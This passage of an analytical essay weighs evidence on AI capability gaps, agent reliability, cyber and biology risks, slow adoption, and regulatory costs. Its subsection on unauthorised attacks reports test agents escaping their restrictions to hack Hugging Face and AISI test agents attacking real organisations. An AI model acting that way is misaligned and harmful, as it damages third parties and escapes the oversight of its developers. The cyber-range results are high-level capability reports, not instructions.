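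If benchmark gains don't carry over to real work, an optimistic projection loses much of its support. That doesn't strengthen the sceptic's case by the same amount, because sceptical tests also have ambiguous items and narrow samples. Doubts about the validity of both kinds of test make the arrival date more uncertain, whether earlier or later than projected.

### The charge that sceptics retreat from gap to gap

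Supporters of the projections complain that sceptics name a task AI can't do, watch a new model do it, and then name another. They have some grounds for this. CFG quotes François Chollet, the sceptic who designed ARC-AGI, as saying that OpenAI's score of 75.7% on his test meant he had to change his worldview about what AI can do.

Sceptics answer that they keep finding new gaps without much difficulty. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes two leading models failing at games that people had solved without special training. Opus 4.7 would settle confidently on a wrong theory of the game. GPT-5.5 produced more hypotheses but struggled to act on the right one. In one game it detected that objects were mirrored, then kept guessing that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong. This looks like a weakness in forming and testing hypotheses, although GPT-6 Astra's scores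 that September suggest better memory management removes much of it.

Both sides have their facts right but conclude too much from them. People who search for tasks that models fail will find some as long as any exist. A new gap therefore shows that AI does not match people everywhere, which is compatible with a projection of dangerous abilities within years. How long the gaps last is more informative. The gap on ARC-AGI lasted about five years and the one on ARC-AGI-2 about 18 months, while models closed well over half the gap on ARC-AGI-3 within six months. That trend supports the projections, though developers also gave each successive version more attention.

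The charge is about the sceptics' past record, and a sceptic can avoid it by predicting that models will keep failing at a specific task until a given date. The same charge can be made against forecasters who push back their predicted date for AGI every few years.

### Reliability and accuracy

The critique holds up best as a claim about rates of improvement, that AI systems are becoming reliable more slowly than they are becoming accurate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 error-free airline tasks from τ-bench.

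The researchers ran each task five times to measure consistency. To measure robustness, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made a fifth of the tool calls fail. To measure predictability, they asked the agent afterwards how confident it was and compared its stated confidence with the result. They used a language model to look for harmful mistakes, such as wrong refunds, and reported safety separately because a rare disaster would barely change an average.

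Their main measure of consistency for a single task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)^2

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

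The size of the lag depends on the scale. The table compares two OpenAI models on the airline tasks, using figures from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Share of the gap to a perfect score that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | about 50% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | about 40% |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | about 65% |
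| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 | about 50% |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 | about 20% |

Accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability by only 8, but reliability started much closer to its maximum. Relative to the room each had left to improve, the two rose at similar rates. Only consistency clearly lagged, and even that is uncertain with 26 tasks. The score for consistent outcomes rose by 0.034, about what a single task would add if its results changed from mixed to uniform. The evidence for a lag therefore comes mostly from GAIA, where Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and 0.61 consistency.

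The consistency formula also gives a low score to a model that is halfway through learning a task. An agent that never succeeds scores 1, and its score falls to 0 if it improves until it succeeds half the time. The least accurate of the 15 agents, at 16.7%, had more consistent outcomes than ten of the others, largely because it failed regularly. Some lag in consistency is therefore expected as models improve.

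Early reports overstated the problem. The preprint's formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, and outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. With the corrected formula and newer models, it ranges from 55% to 87%. Fortune (2026), citing the preprint, reported that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on general tasks and one-seventh as fast on customer service. Those rates predate the correction, and the published paper finds the least progress on the general tasks.

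Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect, and that current models are far from perfect. They are replying to the objection that accuracy gains will eventually solve the problem. In their blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a straight line through their results would reach full reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will follow that line, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they want reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%. If each tenfold cut in errors took two years, an agent at 90% would need eight years to reach 99.999%.

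### How far the reliability critique reaches

*AI's Reliability Gap* develops the critique further. The essay collects ten recent benchmarks and compares a model's chance of succeeding in one run with its chance of succeeding in every run. If the runs are independent, a model that succeeds 80% of the time has a 41% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

A model's failures are often concentrated in particular tasks. On a banking version of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 solved about 37% of tasks in a single run and 21% in all four runs. If every task had the same 37% chance of success, it would have solved only about 2% in all four. The model was evidently reliable on some tasks and consistently failed others. An employer can manage this more easily than random failure, because people can take over the tasks the model fails.

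A reader commenting on the essay suggests handling unreliable AI as the software industry handles unreliable programmers, with more testing and review. Random errors can be reduced by running the model several times and taking the majority answer. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer of five runs is right about 94% of the time. This costs five times as much and doesn't correct errors that the model repeats in every run.

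The essay acknowledges that nobody can yet show with confidence that AI will stay unreliable. Only two of its ten benchmarks had enough results over the previous year to show a trend. Performance on other measures has improved quickly. CFG reports that OpenAI's models made things up in 3.5% of document summaries in late 2023 and 0.8% in early 2025, though summarising a supplied document is a fairly easy task.

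The critique is therefore strong against a projection that AI will soon replace workers without supervision. It is weaker where a person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues think such checking is why programmers adopted AI assistants despite their mistakes.

### Observations that would change the balance

- A score that stays level and well above zero across three generations of models from several companies would count against a projection that includes that ability.
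- So would a failure that persists after testers have changed the format and given the model suitable tools.
- Benchmark gains that vanish when someone rewrites the items would count against any projection based on that benchmark.
- A model that passes newly written items, and uses the same skill in an unfamiliar form, would count in favour, especially if its developer had not trained it for the test.
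- If repeated runs on open-ended tasks such as GAIA's became consistent about as fast as accuracy rose, the reliability critique would lose most of its force.

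## Whether systems with such gaps can still do serious harm

An AI system's failure to count tangled loops makes it safer only if causing harm requires that skill or something that depends on it. A critic who uses present failures to dispute the danger premise must name a harm and show that nobody could cause it without the missing ability. Someone misusing a model can also fill the gaps themselves, for example by reading the clock and choosing the target, and leave the model only the work it does well.

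### Attacks on simulated networks

The best public tests of AI's ability to attack computers come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them. One range takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

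In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, taking over a simulated network despite its trouble with counting loops and regions in a drawing.

A 30% success rate doesn't protect defenders much either, since five independent attempts on similar networks would give an attacker an 83% chance of taking over at least one.

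The models were already much more reliable on shorter tasks. AISI has a set of self-contained tasks in which a model finds and exploits weaknesses in a target system, and six of these tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, even though AISI limited their inference compute. These results don't show the lag in consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found on general assistant tasks, though six tasks are very few and cover only part of a real attack.

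The early ranges were easy targets because they had no defenders, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already got into. Sceptics also accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that they observed GPT-5.5 matching Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but it also means that two companies had models with this ability.

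AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

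AISI found that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had struggled with that kind of work in ARC Prize's games. Critics could fairly cite that weakness in spring, but by December it was little reassurance about the newest models.

Zero Energy still favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A set-up error also let the models start closer to the protected systems than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought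 the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for what the models can do in a network like this one, because a larger budget or human guidance could improve their results. But the test didn't include attacks on a company with a competent security team, so the findings don't establish a floor for those.

### Attacks on real organisations

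A model that can't solve Zero Energy can still be useful to criminals. In November 2026 the NCSC published advice on automated tools that plan an attack, examine the results and adjust the next attempt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the security firm Infrawatch had found such tools running on 8,105 machines. Some may belong to legitimate users, since the tools began as a way for organisations to test their own security. The NCSC argues that attackers are using them against basic weaknesses, such as default or leaked passwords.

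The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which caused outages or let attackers into systems. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the agency believes the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving attackers new abilities. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, says incidents may surge because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale.

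Attributing a particular attack to AI is harder. In late November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took services offline after someone tried to break into its systems. Pension and benefit payments continued, and the department had no evidence that the attack had exposed personal details, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack appeared to involve AI tools, but the government hasn't identified them. IBTimes UK cautions that his statement is not a completed forensic finding. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government and the European Commission among recent targets of AI-assisted attacks.

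The NCSC's evidence indicates that an AI system's elementary failures have little bearing on whether it can do this kind of harm. The evidence also weakens one argument for urgency, because an organisation can replace its default passwords without deciding whether any forecast is right.

Safeguards on the leading models can delay the spread of more advanced abilities, but probably not for long. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would match the more recent gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

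### Agents that attacked without permission

Some of the 2026 incidents involved no criminal. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The two settings differed, but an official who had seen only the Zero Energy result might have wrongly concluded that the model posed no threat to real companies.

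AISI disclosed that during one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

Critics can fairly call these incidents failures of reliability, since the agents didn't stay within the limits people had set. But the harm also depended on the agents being capable enough to break into a company. If ability keeps growing faster than reliability, such incidents become more likely, so here the evidence of unreliability supports the danger premise.

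### Biological weapons

The case is much weaker for biological weapons, because someone has to do physical work that a model can only describe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial on the question. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work out for themselves how to do five tasks, which together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these people, 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet.

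The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Only nine people succeeded, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the chance of success to a 2.6-fold increase.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without them. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

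Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

This supports the critics' complaint that benchmark scores don't carry over to real work. But the obstacles were partly manual skills, which are hard to learn from text, and partly technical errors, which later models may make less often. Neither had much to do with counting letters or solving riddles. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

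The trial also can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who could recognise its mistakes. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and that work would make a real project harder.

A low success rate protects people better in biology than in computing, because a biological attempt takes weeks of manual work, while an attacker can repeat a computer attack for a few hundred dollars. But a single biological success could start an epidemic, so even a small rise in a small probability matters. The trial is a reason to lower the estimated risk from novices using mid-2025 models, but it provides very little evidence about the models available at the end of 2026.

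### Why the weakest step can limit a whole job

Some projections expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, which could put many people out of work before governments can respond. Capability gaps are a serious obstacle to this, because most jobs consist of many steps and a worker has to complete all of them. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by:

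speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the earlier example, where AI makes a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, the whole job gets only 1.25 times faster. If the job originally took 40 hours and someone must now spend two hours checking the AI's output, the speedup falls to about 1.18 times. The next table shows how the speedup changes when AI can do more of the job.

| Share of the job that AI does a thousand times faster | Speed-up of the whole job |
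|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times |

The critics are right that a few missing abilities can keep AI from automating an entire occupation, however well it does the rest of the work. Most of the gain therefore comes from closing the last gaps. AI could have a small effect on the economy for years and then quickly have a large one, so small effects today are weak evidence about what a system with fewer gaps would do.

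This matters for interpreting AI companies' productivity figures for 2026. The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, for example, covers only one step in building a product. If AI speeds up about 57% of the work, the formula also reproduces Redwood Research's estimate that a fourfold speed-up of labour produces a 1.75-fold speed-up of AI progress.

### The argument that AI will spread slowly

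Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on Princeton's study of agent reliability, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use it. A sudden advance in methods doesn't remove the delays in the later stages.

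One delay comes from the harm mistakes can do. The game-playing program AlphaZero could learn in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on the road. Another delay comes from reorganising work. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had not raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, retrained workers and changed how they managed them. Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so developers can't simply train a model on it.

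Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against counting users without asking how much they use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or 25% for the hours in which people used it. These figures are more than two years old, so they describe early adoption better than its current speed.

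They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so their disagreement with supporters of urgency is mostly about what happens after a capable model exists. A better scaling law would do little to settle that disagreement.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants Narayanan and Kapoor's points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but argues that they use them to understate AI's impact. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects to the word "normal". It cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI, and says it is hard to call such a system normal. This is partly a dispute over a label, since Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as normal too. But the objection does show how capable their view allows AI to be, and how heavily that view relies on people staying in control.

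A more damaging objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the delays they describe apply mainly to cautious organisations. Criminals can use a tool as soon as it works often enough, without having to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators as a hospital must. The NCSC's reports suggest that attackers adopted automated tools quickly. AI companies can adopt their own models for research without waiting for anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military uses out of their analysis.

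They also expect AI's risks to arise mainly from deployment rather than development, so they don't consider the speed of progress in methods directly relevant. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against this expectation, because it happened while a developer was testing its agents. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses would not have prevented it. Their argument is strong against forecasts of a sudden economic transformation, but weaker against forecasts of cyberattacks. For catastrophic risks, they rely on making society more resilient rather than on slow adoption alone.

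### Harm caused by the gaps themselves

Unreliable systems can do harm because people trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That made the tool look good on old records, but a warning comes too late to be useful if the doctor has already recognised the illness.

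The objection to a medical tool that misses most of its cases doesn't depend on scaling laws. If critics are right that gaps in ability will persist, they have a stronger reason to want rules on where organisations may rely on AI and how they must test it first. Better models won't necessarily reduce total harm. If a system's error rate halves while people use it three times as much, the number of errors rises by half.

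Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will often give companies enough reason to be careful, and regulation should fill the gaps. They point to self-driving cars, where Cruise fell behind the more cautious Waymo partly because it lost its licence. This works when people can see the accidents and identify the company responsible. But a hospital that buys a prediction tool may not learn for a long time how many patients the tool has missed.

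Failures like these justify rules for the organisations that sell and use AI, such as a requirement to test a medical tool in the hospitals that will rely on it. They don't justify a limit on training runs, which would not have affected Epic's tool. The support for the danger premise also varies by harm.

| Harm | Abilities it needs | Do current gaps block it? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
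| Break-ins at weakly defended organisations | Finding and exploiting familiar weaknesses cheaply and repeatedly | No | Strong, from simulations and the NCSC's reports of real attacks |
| Break-ins at well-defended organisations | The same, plus getting in from outside and evading a security team | Unclear | Moderate, from one hardened range without human defenders |
| Unauthorised attacks by agents under test | Breaking into real systems | No, poor reliability contributes to it | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |
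| A novice making a biological weapon | Accurate technical advice, with manual skill and materials supplied by the person | Largely in mid-2025, unknown for 2026 models | Weak, from one trial with very few successes |
| Very rapid economic transformation | Reliable work on nearly every step of many jobs | Yes, for now | Moderate, from past technologies and early adoption data |
| Harm from unreliable products | Enough apparent ability for people to rely on them | No, the gaps cause it | Strong for particular products, such as the sepsis tool |

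## The opportunity costs of acting on projections

An opportunity cost is the value of the best thing given up when money, time or attention goes to something else. Suppose a regulator has ten engineers and sends four of them to inspect large training runs. It pays their salaries either way, so the opportunity cost is the most useful work the four would otherwise have done, which might be checking hospital software like Epic's sepsis tool. Only the best alternative counts, so the same engineers' time can't be counted as a loss to both hospitals and the fight against deepfakes.

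Acting early on a projection can have five costs of this kind:

- Businesses spend money on compliance that they could have spent on products.
- Useful systems arrive later, or never.
- Governments use up public money and the time of scarce experts.
- Present harms lose political attention.
- The people who gave the warning lose credibility if the forecast fails.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues claim that being unprepared does more harm than preparing too early. Whether that is true depends on the size of all five opportunity costs, but critics have put dollar figures mainly on the first.

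### Compliance costs

City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, reports that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. It cites these figures in an attack on the AI safety movement and its forecasts.

The numbers come from Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), and they describe two different rules. The lower one, $4.4 billion, is his ten-year total for a California privacy rule that makes businesses assess the risks of processing personal data, based on the state's own low assumptions. The upper one, $177.4 billion, is for another California rule, which lets consumers opt out of automated decisions on matters such as loans, housing and jobs. Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and guess the hours needed, then calculated the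 total from the highest guess by xAI's Grok. Neither rule targets frontier models, and City Journal concedes that its range leaves out the measures AI safety groups want.

The range is so wide because the estimates multiply several uncertain quantities.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that must comply | 13,082 | 52,326 |
| First-year hours, risk assessments | 90 (ChatGPT) | 580 (highest of Claude and Grok) |
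| First-year hours, automated decisions | 80 (ChatGPT) | 730 (Grok) |
| Hourly cost of assessing risks | $56.40 (own staff) | $148 (consultant) |
| Hourly cost of programming | $91.14 (own staff) | $395 (contractor) |
| Each later year, as a share of the first (state's estimate) | 15% | 30% |

For the automated-decision rule, the lowest and highest first-year costs one could build from this table differ by a factor of nearly 160.

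The totals also look about ten times too high. Rinehart quotes the state's estimate that risk assessments would cost $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. Those figures add up to between $486 million and $765 million over ten years before discounting, but he gives $4.4 billion to $7 billion. The chatbot totals seem to have the same problem. If all 52,326 businesses spent Grok's 730 hours every year for ten years at the programmers' wage, the total would be about $35 billion, a fifth of the published figure. Dividing City Journal's range by ten gives roughly $0.4 billion to $18 billion.

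Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that objects to California's rule on algorithms, puts the rule's projected cost at over half a billion dollars, far below the $18 billion to $28 billion that Rinehart derives from the state's own estimates. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* applies the chatbot method to another proposal, AB 1018, and estimates a ten-year cost between billions and low trillions of dollars, a range so wide that it is not much use to a legislator. It acknowledges that the estimate includes more companies than the law would probably cover.

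Rinehart calls all his own estimates "heroic", and official estimates are not reliable either. He cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found one federal estimate of paperwork too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

One rule in Rinehart's article does resemble what advocates of urgent policy ask for. The US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to it every quarter. City Journal cites a compliance burden of up to 1,140 hours per business for this rule, then describes dozens of such regulations applying to tens of thousands of companies. But the department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. The 1,140-hour figure was Claude's guess. ChatGPT's was 280 hours and Grok's was 380, and the official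 figure works out at 333. The rule was also only a proposal, made under the Biden order that President Trump had revoked two months before Rinehart wrote. The highest outside estimate he reports is $815,500 a year per company. That comes to about $12 million a year for 15 companies, while a single pretraining run costs $200 million in Epoch AI's example.

Compliance costs are a weak objection to reporting duties for a few very large developers, but a much stronger one to broad rules on everyone who uses AI. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that differing state laws favour incumbents, whose compliance departments are far larger than entire startups. Crenshaw reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local laws. A threshold high enough to exclude startups avoids most of this burden, but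 state laws on hiring or lending software have no such threshold.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, use the projection to answer the objection. If AI improves as forecasters expect, it will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and by itself. Regulating early would then cost least when the rules are most needed. If progress stalls, though, firms will go on paying people to comply with rules against a danger that hasn't arrived. A company that leaves its legal duties to an AI agent also needs the agent to perform consistently, and agents' consistency has improved slowly.

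### Delayed benefits

In *Compounding Intelligence*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Nabeel Qureshi (2024) accepts most of the scaling argument but rejects most of the policies based on it. He expects models to keep improving as compute and data grow, and he thinks people should prepare for superhuman AI by the end of the decade even if the chances are low. He also expects AI to be one of the most important productivity-enhancing innovations of our time, and he fears that premature rules would stifle it.

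His main example is nuclear energy. By his account, American regulators approved no new reactor from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 until 2012. The country lost decades of reactor innovation and was still at risk of nuclear war.

Qureshi writes that onerous regulation would fail a cost-benefit analysis, but he doesn't carry one out. He relies on the claim that AI had done minuscule actual harm, which was easier to defend in 2024 than after the break-ins of 2026. He also argues that attempts to curb AI would be futile, because chips and open models would improve anyway. That weakens his objection to regulation, since a rule that can't slow AI can't delay its benefits much either, except in the country that adopts it.

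He opposes monitoring all computing chips, licensing open-source models, and making evaluations compulsory while researchers are still learning what to measure. He calls it "eminently reasonable" to require that developers disclose large training runs and that large data centres check who their customers are.

In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, writes that AI might design a vaccine that works against all dangerous viruses. Researchers across Stanford tell him that AI is speeding up their work. He also writes that self-driving vehicles could cut the toll of road accidents, which kill over a million people a year, by 80 to 90%.

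If the whole world switched to self-driving vehicles 90 days later than it could have, about 200,000 more people would die. But if an AI company waited 90 days before deploying a new model, that wouldn't delay the switch by 90 days. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, self-driving cars have been delayed mainly by the need to learn safely on the road.

Kaplan was replying to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants countries to prohibit AI that is vastly more capable than people and fully autonomous. Most of Kaplan's examples don't need such a system. He credits the gains at Stanford to "merely the current early wave of AI systems". His strongest example is a universal vaccine, because a model that could design one might come close to what the treaty would forbid.

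His stronger argument is about enforcement. Nobody has a test that separates superintelligence from what came before it, or research that leads there from research that doesn't, so he argues that a government that took the ban seriously would have to stop all related work and withdraw today's leading models. Supporters of a treaty partly agree. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes to ban large training runs and restrict research, and acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), avoids having to make that distinction by banning every system above a set amount of compute. That is easier to check, but it would also ban large medical models.

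Whether a measure would delay the benefits Kaplan and Qureshi have in mind therefore depends on what it stops.

| Measure | What it would hold up | Benefits at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs | Nothing, apart from some paperwork | None of those named |
| Independent tests before release | New frontier models, probably by weeks or months | Better research tools, for a short time |
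| The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill | Advanced models, until a new federal body is ready | Research and vaccine design that need better models |
| A ban on superintelligence alone | Systems that don't exist yet | Few at first, unknown later |
| A global compute cap | Every model above the cap, whatever its purpose | Potentially large, depending on the cap |

Kaplan himself wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, so little dispute remains about testing. His and Qureshi's arguments are much stronger against pauses and caps.

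### Public money and expert time

Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued in 2023 that prioritizing hypothetical dangers over existing harms diverts valuable resources and legislators' attention.

Funders might have to move a lot of money to give safety and ethical use the third of AI research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues ask for. If the present share is about 2%, in line with their estimate for publications, raising it to 33% of a fixed budget would cut funding for all other AI research by almost a third. Work on present harms wouldn't bear the whole cut, because "ethical use" also covers work on biased or unreliable products.

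Early grant records don't show the diversion that Buolamwini feared. In 2021, the Ford Foundation awarded her organisation $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it awarded $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Funders might have given still more without the extinction debate, and a few grants from one year are no evidence about government budgets in 2026.

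Expert time is harder to replace than money, because a legislature can double an agency's budget in one vote but not the number of people who know how to audit an AI model. The skills needed for distant and current risks overlap, however, so less is lost if one agency handles both. An engineer who has learned to catch a frontier model exploiting a flawed benchmark is better prepared to notice that a hospital's prediction tool relies on the doctor's own prescriptions. The loss is greatest when a government sets up a separate body for distant risks and staffs it with people from agencies that deal with current ones.

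### Political attention

In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disagrees with the editorial and counts it among several attempts to push the question of extinction aside. Kaplan, like *Nature*, complains that talk of an apocalypse distracts people from the task at hand.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction among the public in three online survey experiments in 2024. The experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants outside the control group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The control group saw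 none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The numbers in brackets are P values adjusted for multiple comparisons. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

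| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (0.00) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If existential headlines distracted people, these effects should be negative. Only one effect is negative, and it narrowly missed significance in the second study and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

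The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect opinions, but they provide little evidence about legislatures and budgets. A respondent can rate every danger highly, but a committee with time for only one AI bill this year has to choose. The participants also answered after a single set of headlines, whereas politicians hear from lobbyists and journalists for months. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the result that the claim about distraction "simply is not true", which is more than a survey can show.

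Extinction warnings may also be poor at capturing attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of these researchers work for advocacy groups, and their preprint came out before the incidents of 2026.

Government action in 2023 gives mixed evidence on whether warnings about extreme dangers crowded out work on present harms. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside large training runs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. But at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme dangers, and the organisers said that other national and international bodies were already handling bias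 and misinformation. Neither case is conclusive, because nobody can observe what either government would have done without the warnings.

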